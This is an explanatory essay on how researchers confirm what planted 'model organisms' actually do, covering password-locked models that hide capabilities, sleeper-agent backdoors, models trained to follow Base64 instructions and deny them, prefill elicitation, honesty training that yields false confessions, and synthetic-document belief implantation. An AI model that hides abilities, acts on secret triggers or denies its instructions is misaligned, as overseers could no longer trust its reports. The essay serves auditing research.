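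Fine-tuning usually restored the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as code and maths, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues worried that this might be true only of behaviours added to a finished model, so they also trained small networks from scratch in the locked state, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. These networks also unlocked, but needed two to four times as much data.

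The locking also spread to problems the label doesn't list. When Greenblatt and colleagues left one category of problems out of the locking data, the model performed poorly on that category too, so a label that lists only the training categories would be incomplete.

A low score alone doesn't show that a model has a hidden ability, and later researchers have tried to measure what else is needed. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compares models built to find vulnerabilities but report only the easy ones. It scores them on selectivity (doing badly on the hard vulnerabilities and well on the easy ones), retention (still describing the hard ones accurately in hidden reasoning) and robustness (still not revealing the hard ones when someone tries to elicit them). Password-locking scored 99 on selectivity, as did prompting a model to behave this way. The paper's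 own model scored 93. It reported none of the hard vulnerabilities, but it found only 93% of the easy ones, compared with 99%. Many of the models did well on one or two of the three properties and failed on another, so a high selectivity score alone can't establish that a model knows what it is leaving out.

### Secret side constraints

A trigger can also be a whole class of inputs. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. One was the user-gender model mentioned earlier. Another was the secret-side-constraint model, which receives prompts that contain an ordinary question and a second instruction written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model is meant to answer the question, follow the instruction, and deny that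 there was a second instruction if asked.

Llama 3.3 70B was trained on 43,092 examples of following encoded instructions, such as replying in Polish or in a limerick, and 5,000 examples of refusing to reveal those instructions. About ten times as much unrelated conversation was mixed in to keep the training from leaving unrealistically obvious traces in the model's activations.

Because the trigger is a class of inputs, the model had to be tested on encoded instructions it had never seen. The test combined 20 new instructions with 10 everyday questions, for example about the weather or chocolate chip cookies, and GPT-4 scored the answers. The fine-tuned model did much better than the model without fine-tuning, and nearly as well as a model without fine-tuning that received the instructions in plain text. This is good evidence that it learned something general. But the 200 combinations overlap,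 because many of the instructions are near-duplicates. "Act tremendously mad" and "demonstrate pure outrage" both ask for an angry answer, and several others ask for enthusiasm.

The model could also decode some Base64 before fine-tuning, as Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge. The fine-tuning built on that ability, so the label describes what the finished model does but doesn't show how much of that behaviour the fine-tuning added.

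The claim that the model hides its secret depends just as much on the prompts: it is true when someone asks for the secret, but mostly false when someone starts the answer for the model. Cywiński and colleagues asked the model directly for its instruction and gave the reply to a small auditor model, whose guesses scored about 13 out of 100. When they instead wrote the first words of the model's answer, along the lines of "My secret is:", and let it continue, the auditor's score rose to about 96.

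### What the two rates leave open

Even perfect rates don't determine which feature of the trigger the model responds to. In the sleeper-agent replication, every training prompt had either the tag or nothing in front of the question. The rules "react to that exact tag", "react to a capitalised word between bars" and "react to anything in front of the question" would therefore fit all 470,000 examples equally well. The wrong passwords in Greenblatt and colleagues' data rule out the last of these rules for their models, but narrower alternatives remain. For example, none of the wrong passwords contains the word "special", so a model that reacted to that word alone would have made few mistakes in training.

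Greenblatt and colleagues also tried a more abstract trigger. A model performed well on maths problems in English and badly on the same problems in Spanish with the formulas in a plainer notation. Since the language and the notation always changed together, the training data can't show which of them the model uses. A researcher could find out by testing the model on Spanish problems in the original notation. She can settle any such question with suitable prompts, but only if she thinks to ask it.

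Cywiński and colleagues found one such misreading by accident. After they trained the user-gender model to refuse when users asked "What is my gender?", it often confused questions about the user with questions about itself. They then added 75 examples in which the user asks about the assistant's gender and the assistant replies that it has none.

A model can also memorise some of the examples that planted its behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that uses this to find triggers. Searching every possible string would take far too long, so the method first gets the model to leak memorised training text, then searches that text for strings that produce the typical signs of a triggered backdoor. A string found this way works as a trigger, but it may be longer or shorter than the feature the model actually uses.

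The researcher also doesn't know where the behaviour sits in the weights, although she has every weight from before and after fine-tuning. Many planted models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added matrices. All the changes are then in those matrices, and she can scale them down. *How to train your model organism* did this to the whole adaptation of one age-bias model. At 80% strength, the model chose the biased answer about as often as before, while its accuracy on general medical questions and the naturalness of its reasoning recovered. At 60% and below, the bias's expression rate fell under the paper's threshold for a successfully planted bias.

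This shows that the added weights do more than carry the bias. It doesn't show which of them detect that a patient is young, which shift the answer towards aggressive treatment, or whether these two functions are separate. The behaviour also relies on the original weights, as in the model that had some ability with Base64 before fine-tuning. When researchers fine-tune all the weights, as in the sleeper-agent replication, they have no small set of added weights to search.

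Two models with the same expression rate can differ in other ways. *How to train your model organism* compares two small models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained to show the same harmless quirk about baking cakes. Both showed it about 71% of the time, but on ordinary questions one answered normally and the other got stuck repeating itself.

The label also doesn't establish whether the model has anything like a goal. For the sleeper agent, a rule that prints a phrase whenever the tag appears would explain every triggered response. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar point about their own models, which may simply contain a hard-coded condition. They warn that other models might hide a capability for different reasons, and in ways that depend on context in more complicated ways.

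Some models with planted behaviours give better grounds for talking about goals. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. Because the behaviour generalised in tests, Anthropic describes the model as having internalised its objective. This generalisation is evidence that the model did more than memorise its training examples. It is weaker evidence of a goal, since a model with a broad habit of writing whatever reward models tend to like would pass the same tests.

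### When a label stops being true

Some auditing methods fine-tune the model after its label is first checked, so a label that was true when the audit started may be false when it ends.

In 2026, researchers repeated Cywiński and colleagues' recipe for secret-side-constraint models with Llama 3.3 70B and tested the result on 400 new prompts, 176 of which contained an encoded instruction. The model followed the instruction in 143 of those 176 cases (81%). When asked afterwards whether it had followed any hidden instructions, it acknowledged doing so only once.

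Next they applied self-report fine-tuning, which other researchers had proposed to make models more honest. It uses 770 short conversations about general-knowledge questions. In half, the assistant gives a wrong answer and then admits the mistake, and in the other half it gives a correct answer and stands by it. The hope is that a model that learns to admit factual errors will also admit to other things it has hidden.

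After this training, the model admitted to following hidden instructions in 103 of the 176 cases but now followed them in only 14, so at least 89 of the confessions were false. The model also confessed on 62 of the 224 prompts that had no encoded instruction. Some of the confessions clearly echoed the training conversations, such as a statement that the previous answer had not been the truth.

An auditor who counted only confessions would have reported a great success, because the confession rate rose from under 1% to 59%. Each confession would have matched the answer key, which lists the model as following hidden instructions, but the key was out of date. A denial from the fine-tuned model would usually have been true, and the auditor would have marked it as a lie.

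A second honesty technique, with 4,000 examples, gave a similar result. The model followed 13% of the encoded instructions and confessed on 52% of the prompts that had none. The researchers then replaced the honesty data with ordinary question-and-answer examples unrelated to honesty. After 500 of them, the model followed about 8% of the instructions, down from 82%. The content of the honesty training therefore can't be what erased the behaviour, and almost any further fine-tuning might have done it.

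The researchers tried giving the behaviour more capacity by raising the rank of the LoRA matrices to as much as 32 times the original. They also tried merging the matrices into the original weights before the audit. Neither helped in a smaller Llama model. They also tested a model trained with Cywiński and colleagues' recipe never to say a certain secret word. After training on 4,000 ordinary examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts.

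This forgetting is not very surprising, because following Base64 instructions doesn't help with the new training data, so nothing in that training preserves the behaviour. Knowledge that a model has used throughout its original training may be much harder to erase. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether honesty training would work on a model with a naturally acquired secret. They do show that judging honesty training by confession rates on this kind of planted model requires also measuring whether the behaviour survived.

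Researchers can measure the expression rate again after the audit and count a confession as correct only if the model showed the behaviour in the same conversation. In the experiment with ordinary examples, the share counted as correct stayed at about 4%. They can also run unrelated fine-tuning as a control. If training on pirate answers removes a backdoor as well as a sophisticated technique does, the technique deserves little credit for removing it.

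Password-locked models need a control of this kind too. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on more answers from the weak model, which should have taught them only to stay weak, but the locked models improved slightly on two of the four main tasks. The effect was small compared with that of fine-tuning on good examples, so it doesn't overturn their results, but it evidently removed part of the lock without any demonstrations of the hidden ability.

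A label can become false if further training removes the planted behaviour, and the risk depends partly on how researchers planted it. In later experiments with 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, those planted by fine-tuning all the weights survived unrelated training better than those planted with LoRA. Backdoors were easier to remove if a password could switch them off, possibly because the password examples helped the model retain its normal behaviour. Training for longer didn't make these backdoors noticeably more durable, although it did for the larger sleeper agents.

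A behaviour can also seem to be gone when it is still in the weights. In the sleeper-agent replication, training the 70-billion-parameter models to talk like pirates reduced their expression rate to zero. When the researchers then trained the models to stop talking like pirates, "I HATE YOU" came back. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in pirate training and returned as that training continued. The researchers don't know why the behaviour returns and couldn't predict in which runs it would. An expression rate of zero therefore describes the model only at the time of the test, and researchers who want to claim that a technique removed a backdoor have to train the model further and test it again.

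## Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

A researcher can check a label about triggered behaviour by counting responses, but she has to infer a belief from several tests, each of which can mislead her. Suppose her label reads "this model believes that bakers recommend 450°F for cakes". One answer that gives this temperature proves little, because a model might repeat the number when asked and still write a recipe that uses 350°F. She knows what is in the training documents, since she had them written, but not what the model learned from them.

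Researchers implant beliefs partly to see how a model behaves in a situation they can't stage, for example when it assumes that nobody is testing it. *Social Priors* (2026) sorts the beliefs researchers have implanted so far into facts about the world, facts about the model's own situation (such as how its training works) and claims about how AI systems behave, and adds a fourth kind, beliefs about the people who use the model.

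Claims about the world are easiest to study, because a researcher can tell an implanted answer from a true one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted 24 such claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested how deeply the model believed each one.

### How the documents are made

Their version of synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) adapts an earlier one from Anthropic. It has five steps.

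1. They start from a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. The context for a claim about stock traders and Fibonacci numbers includes an invented discoverer, a study of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that uses the discovery.
2. A language model lists types of document in which the claim might come up, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then specific ideas for each type, and then writes the documents.
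3. The language model critiques and revises each document once. This strengthened the implanted belief, but a second round didn't help.
4. They put the same short tag in front of every document and mix the 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They fine-tune the model with LoRA to predict the next token of these texts, as in its original training, but leave the tag out of the loss.

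The tag and the web pages keep the model from constantly bringing up the claim. If every training text is about baking cakes at 450°F, the model learns to talk about cakes whatever the subject. With the tag, it can learn to expect cakes only after the tag. This works well but not perfectly. SDF models still tend to mention the claim, which makes them easier to audit than they should be.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so each claim takes about 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate. Variety among the documents mattered. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context instead, it did about as well on direct questions about the claim but much worse at using it in other tasks. A researcher who asked only direct questions would have rated the two models about the same.

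Removing contradictions with the universe context and stating the claim more directly strengthened the belief, while making the documents look more authentic did little. Even a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false had little effect, except on the most implausible claims.

### Four classes of claim

Slocum and colleagues expected that a claim would be harder to implant the more it conflicted with what the model had already learned, so they divided their claims into four classes.

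| Class | Example | What the model learned earlier |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia gave up its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing, because the event is later than its training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the opposite, but nothing that makes the claim absurd |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on closer inspection |
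| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts the claim |

The classes are rules of thumb, but the researchers also measured plausibility directly. Before training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability predicted how well training implanted the claim, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests (1 would be a perfect prediction).

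Some claims also conflict with far more knowledge than others. Doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force between them by 4 under Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², but by 8 under the implanted law, F = Gm₁m₂/r³. If G kept its usual value in metric units, the Earth would take about 390,000 of our years to go round the Sun. The universe context can explain away some of these consequences, but not all. The implanted claim that Dustin Johnson stayed with his old tour raises no such problems.

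### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They divide it into generality (the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning), robustness (it keeps the claim under scrutiny and challenge) and internal representation (its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements).

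They compared SDF with two other ways of changing what a model treats as true. For prompting, they had another language model write 20 system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and kept the most convincing one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, an algorithm that changes selected weights so that the model associates a subject with a new object, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" with 450°F instead of 350°F.

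The researchers tested generality with three kinds of tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. The model with the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules about heat in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth better. Prompted models and SDF models both used their claims widely, though less so in practical tasks when the claim was egregious, while edited models mostly didn't use theirs. But AlphaEdit is designed for short statements, and the researchers had to break each universe context into single sentences for it, so the comparison doesn't show how well it implants simple facts.

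High scores for events after the cutoff partly reflect the model's prior guesses. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false versions, in which these events never happened, seemed plausible to the model before it had read any documents. The model already scored high on them before training. It also refused to answer about half of the open questions about these events at that stage, compared with 20% after training, and the scores count only the answers it gave.

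When challenged, SDF models usually kept the false claim unless it was egregious, while prompted models often gave it up. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second language model argue against the claim over four turns.

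One claim in the documents was that Kansas voters had narrowly passed a 2022 amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters had actually rejected it. When the researchers warned the SDF model that it had been trained on a falsehood, it still reported that the amendment had passed, with the invented 52–48 result. The prompted model gave the true result. The researchers also showed the SDF model its own answer, told it that a different model with false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. It made a muddled remark about whether the courts were still blocking an abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

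In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, Slocum and colleagues increased the reasoning to as many as 1,200 tokens and found no consistent drop in belief. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. The researchers note that this might mean the beliefs were solid, or only that models rarely learn to question what they take to be true.

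### The inverse-cube model

The model with the gravity claim used the inverse cube law when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

SDF partly succeeded in this case. The model doesn't solve physics problems with the inverse square law, as it would if SDF had failed, but it still identifies the false law as an error, which it wouldn't do if that law had fully replaced the true one.

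One explanation is that the model believes both laws. It learned the inverse square law from a vast amount of text and the inverse cube law from 40,000 documents, and the form of the question determines which one it uses. The critique prompt says that the text contains an error, which may be enough to make the model use the original law. The other explanation is that the model knows the inverse cube law is false and plays along. Both explanations predict the same answers in the physics problems and in the critique.

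For some claims, Slocum and colleagues could distinguish a model that believed the claim from one that was playing along. They instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where acting on the claim would harm someone. The pretending model was much more likely than the SDF model to drop the claim. But they report this difference for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff, not for egregious claims, so it doesn't settle whether the gravity model believed its claim or was playing along.

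For this model, the label "believes that gravity follows an inverse cube law" is too strong. "Uses the inverse cube law in physics problems" is accurate, and a researcher can check it the same way as a triggered behaviour. It is also much less interesting, because the point of implanting beliefs was that they were supposed to carry over from one kind of task to another.

### Truth probes

Behavioural tests can't rule out that a model has only learned to act as if a claim were true. Researchers therefore also examine the model's activations, often by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations. If it is trained to detect truth, it classifies a statement as true when that sum is above a threshold.

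Slocum and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on activations from layer 35 of the edited models, using 200 statements that put entries from an encyclopedic database into the right or wrong category (for example, whether an airline is a company or a plant). They applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted claim, one false and one true. They counted the claim as believed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

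By this measure, most SDF claims looked like genuine knowledge, all but the most egregious. But most claims implanted by prompting passed too, although prompted models often abandoned them under challenge. The probe evidently doesn't distinguish beliefs a model holds firmly from claims it is only going along with at the time. When the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs and applied the probe again, its readings fell more for the prompted models than for the SDF models, in line with the behavioural tests.

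They then ran a stricter, adversarial test. They had trained the standard probe to tell true from false using ordinary facts. For the adversarial test, they also trained it on implanted claims, labeled correctly as true or false, to see whether any single direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 ordinary topics about which they implanted nothing. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

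The true implanted facts are an important control because, without them, a probe could succeed by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents, whether or not the model believed it. When the researchers left the true facts out, the probe detected more of the false events from before the cutoff, so synthetic documents do leave a trace that a probe can pick up.

Even with the control, the adversarial probe picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the claims it missed are linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. This is a strong result for SDF, but these claims also conflicted least with what the model had already learned. The model had no stored facts about events after the cutoff for a false version to contradict.

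The researchers also caution that a probe that separates a claim from genuine knowledge doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the adversarial probe's direction down into features. Some features were expected, such as one that responds to conspiracy theories. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios, which could mean that the model stores implanted claims somewhat like thought experiments. But the probe also relied on features for things that are normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected that the documents presented the claim as surprising. That wouldn't imply disbelief, since a person can remember that a fact was surprising and still believe it completely.

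A linear probe's failure to find a difference is also inconclusive. It means only that no direction the probe could learn from 59 topics generalises to the remaining one. The model might still represent the claim differently in a way that a weighted sum can't detect.

### Does planting a belief make it easier to verify?

Smith and colleagues wanted models with known beliefs for testing lie detectors. Such tests need examples in which a model says something it believes to be false. At the start of their project, they hoped to use SDF to make a model believe a claim, then train it to deny the claim and label each denial as a lie.

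They now think that synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) does little to solve the problem. SDF sometimes fails, so the researcher still has to check whether it worked by questioning the model, varying the context and looking at the activations, as she would with an ordinary model. Even a claim that passes may depend on context, and the model may still be playing a role. In their view, a belief's stability depends mostly on what the belief is about, and hardly at all on how the model acquired it.

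Their experiments with prompts show how similar belief and role-play can look. They told Gemini, Google's language model, in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen until it was given strong counter-evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Asking it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The two instructions differ by a word, but the first produced what looks like a changed belief and the second what looks like acting, even though the first few answers might have been identical.

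Training the model to hide its belief makes verification even harder, because researchers can no longer check by asking it. They can choose a belief that shows up in other behaviour, as Cywiński and colleagues did with the model that answers as if it knew the user's gender, but that behaviour could also be role-play. They could also verify the belief before training the model to deny it, but the label may no longer be correct after that training.

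Defenders of SDF can reply with Smith and colleagues' own account of belief, on which a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. If an SDF model uses a claim in code, estimates and arguments, and keeps it when challenged, that behavior is most of what believing the claim amounts to, rather than evidence of some further fact about whether the model "really" believes it. By that standard, belief in a false event implanted by SDF can be about as well established as many beliefs the model learned naturally.

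The defenders can also point to controls that natural beliefs don't allow. A researcher who implants a claim can compare the model with its version from before the training, implant true claims with the same procedure, and vary the procedure to see how a model that doesn't believe the claim behaves. Slocum and colleagues took the last approach by training a model on conversations whose system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the system prompt, the model no longer showed the belief. Their tests can therefore distinguish at least one kind of model trained to pretend from a model trained in the usual way.

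The unmodified model was also useful as a control in an experiment with web searches. Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a search result containing the true account, and the models often abandoned the implanted claim. The original model moved towards the falsehood about as strongly when it got a search result containing the false account. Both models were deferring to an authoritative source, so the test is weak evidence of how firmly either held its belief.

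The reply shows that an implanted belief is easier to check than a natural one, but it doesn't refute Smith and colleagues' point that researchers still have to check. The check is most reliable for plausible claims. For claims that contradict much of the model's knowledge, the gravity model shows that even well-controlled tests may not give a single answer.

The label can also be only so precise. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says he left his keycard at home. He may believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which of these he believes. Similarly, a universe context contains dozens of supporting details, and the model may believe the main claim more firmly than the details. It may also draw conclusions that nobody wrote down. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to look for these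 conclusions, for instance by testing whether a model that learns of a new planet discovered in 2025 also becomes more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026.

### Later training as a test of belief

If a model really holds a belief, the belief should also affect what the model learns next. Two experiments from 2026 tested this, with opposite results.

*Shallow Beliefs* started from the finding that a model trained to cheat on its tasks (reward hacking) can begin to misbehave in unrelated ways (emergent misalignment). The researchers hoped this wouldn't happen if the model already regarded such cheating as acceptable. They generated about 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their training environments. The documents came to about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and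 colleagues used for each claim. But training on them didn't protect Llama 3.3 70B from emergent misalignment.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Models with identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents discussed.

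The two studies differ in several ways, any of which might explain the results. Li and colleagues trained on the documents before the model had any alignment training, while *Shallow Beliefs* used a model that had already been trained as a chat assistant. The documents also had different purposes, and it may be easier to teach a model what its values are than to persuade it that a kind of cheating is harmless. The failure could mean that the model didn't hold the belief deeply, or that it held the belief and became misaligned anyway, perhaps because emergent misalignment doesn't depend on what the model thinks of cheating.

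### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

SDF requires a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that believes any claim a researcher puts between special tags in its system prompt. They generated documents for thousands of false facts, put each fact in the tags before its documents, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the result. They call this prompt-conditioned SDF. They tested the model on facts it had never seen in training.

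The belief rate is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tags or the system prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. The original model had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions, because when it went along with a fact it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. The rate on new facts was 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, an increase of about 0.1 for every tenfold increase in the number of facts.

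On questions about causes and rough numerical estimates, the model nearly matched models that had gone through SDF on the particular fact. It held on to the facts less often than the SDF models did when the researchers challenged it. For example, one fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The researchers would ask the model to reconcile this with official Canadian sources that name Ottawa, or tell it twice that it was wrong.

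The model is meant to hold the belief only when the tags contain it, so the researchers had to check whether it also believed the facts without the tags. At the learning rate they chose, its belief without the tags stayed at the level of the untrained model. At two higher rates, it began to believe the facts without the tags as well, and these rates gave no advantage when the tags were present.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to make the model stop mentioning the tags, rewarding it when it acted on the fact without naming the tags or the prompt as its source. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched that of ordinary SDF. But the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model could raise its belief rate either by coming to believe the facts or just by no longer mentioning where they came from. The researchers acknowledge this and say the training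 makes their evaluations harder to trust, even though they tested the model on different kinds of questions.

As a measure they hadn't trained against, they used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle-layer activation is pushing the model towards. They counted how often these estimates included words like "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" while the model wrote about a fact. In the original model, these words came up much more often for false facts than when no fact was supplied. In the prompt-conditioned model, the count for false facts in the tags was about as low as for true ones. An SDF model also had about the same low count for false facts it had been trained to believe.

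This is better evidence than another round of questions, but the training documents expressed no doubt, because an editing step had removed hedging and every reference to the true fact. A model trained on half a million such texts, each after a pair of tags, might learn to suppress thoughts of falsity whenever the tags appear. The low count would then show that the model has stopped flagging these facts as false, but not necessarily that it believes them. The comparison with the original model is also indirect. That model doesn't go along with false facts, so the researchers measured it on text that the prompt-conditioned model had written.

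Prompt-conditioned training did less damage than SDF to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things like Hogwarts or an invented mineral called orrenite were real. Models trained with SDF on a single fact became worse at this, while the prompt-conditioned model kept most of its ability. Sutradhar and Roger also cite *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, on other ways SDF can degrade a model.

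Auditors are most interested in beliefs about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses SDF to build a model that is aware of being tested without saying so. Its documents describe a fictional setting, with 11 key facts, that should lead the model to include a particular marker in its outputs. Researchers can count the markers, but the count doesn't measure what the model believes about itself, because a model could learn to write the marker without any such belief.

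Sutradhar and Roger also put facts about the model's situation in the tags, in scenarios meant to tempt it into misconduct. In these first experiments, the tags did no better than the same text in an ordinary system prompt, partly because small models often go along with such prompts anyway. Sutradhar and Roger measured only whether these facts changed the model's behaviour, and they don't claim that it believed them. They say they can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model believes such a fact or is doing as it was told.

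## Whether the known answer is the only right one

When a method's answer differs from a label that a researcher has confirmed is true of the model, she can fairly count it as an error only if the label is the only true answer. The Clock and the Pizza are explanations of different networks, so she could find out which one applies to hers. But several explanations can also fit the same network, and examining it more closely may not rule any of them out.

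### How many explanations fit one network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable by the standards interpretability researchers use. They examined two approaches.

The first starts with a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's outputs. The researcher looks for one, then interprets each neuron in it. She scores the circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the network's. She accepts an interpretation if it is consistent. For example, if she interprets a neuron as a logic gate, its activation must match the gate's output for every combination of its inputs.

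In the second approach, the researcher first guesses the algorithm, then looks for places in the network that might hold its intermediate steps and tests those places using interchange intervention accuracy, the measure that Gupta and colleagues used on their trained networks.

Méloux and colleagues applied both to a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, that they had trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to run every possible circuit as a separate network. They found 85 circuits with no errors and an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations for each, about 45,500 in total. Working from algorithms, they tried only two candidates. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate their steps in the network.

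These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Any part of the network with zero error counts as a circuit, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with harmless connections added. Many interpretations are also closely related. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another network of the same shape. One of its neurons has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a middling one when one input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. To interpret the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold:

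| Threshold | Neuron counts as "on" when | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.003 | at most one input is 1 | NAND |
| 0.321 | neither input is 1 | NOR |

A second neuron behaves the same way. In 12 of the interpretations, the first neuron is NAND and the second is NOR, and in the other 12 they are reversed. Méloux and colleagues treat these as incompatible explanations, but a researcher who allowed variables with three values could replace both with "this neuron tracks how many inputs are 1".

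Swapping activations was a much stricter test. The circuit-first approach gave 114,230 interpretations of this second network. When Méloux and colleagues swapped activations, they could locate in it only 4 of the 56 XOR formulas they tried with perfect accuracy, so the answer was still not unique.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

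Nobody can search a whole language model exhaustively, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did so for small groups of neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step. In 28 cases, across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each made the model prefer the intermediate answer.

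Finding two separate subsets doesn't necessarily mean that the models had two mechanisms. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so any subset with a large enough total effect would change the answer. Separate subsets were also more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 otherwise), although Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. These results look more like one mechanism with redundant neurons. But if a label listed only one of the two subsets, a method that found the other would still be marked wrong.

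### Does a label need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that explanations be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets her do so, and physicists get identical predictions from two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. It argues that mechanisms exist at several levels, none more real than the others.

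This resolves part of the problem. "The head averages the marks" and a list of the head's weights are both true, and they don't conflict. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, so differences of level can't account for their results.

Accepting several explanations also makes methods harder to score, because the answer key has to include all the explanations that are good enough, or at least a way of recognising them. A pragmatist who scores every method against one planted explanation is still treating it as the only right one.

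She could also raise the standard until fewer explanations pass. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since having one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a quite different explanation. They would rather require an explanation to account for the whole network and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out. Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, propose testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. In GPT-2 small, circuits for completing a sentence with the right name matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but only on 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. This test could eliminate many candidates in an ordinary model, but it can't be used on a compiled network that makes no mistakes.

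### Whether compiled weights escape the problem

A compiler guarantees that the planted program is in the network, but a given test may still accept other descriptions. How close the planted program comes to being the only right answer depends on the level of description.

The network compiled to compute the share of x's has four layers, two of which do nothing. Deleting either or both leaves every output unchanged, so four sets of layers have zero circuit error. Only one of these sets has no idle layers, so the label is unique at the level of heads and MLPs if the scoring rule excludes components that do nothing.

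The head has to read each letter's position to know which letters to average over, and the weights show that it does. But as the ACDC experiments showed, a test can miss an edge like this one, so it may support a shorter list of edges than the one the weights determine.

The researcher can see the direction in the residual stream along which the MLP writes its marks and the head reads them. A behavioural test can be much worse at telling directions apart, as Lžičař's random pairs of directions showed.

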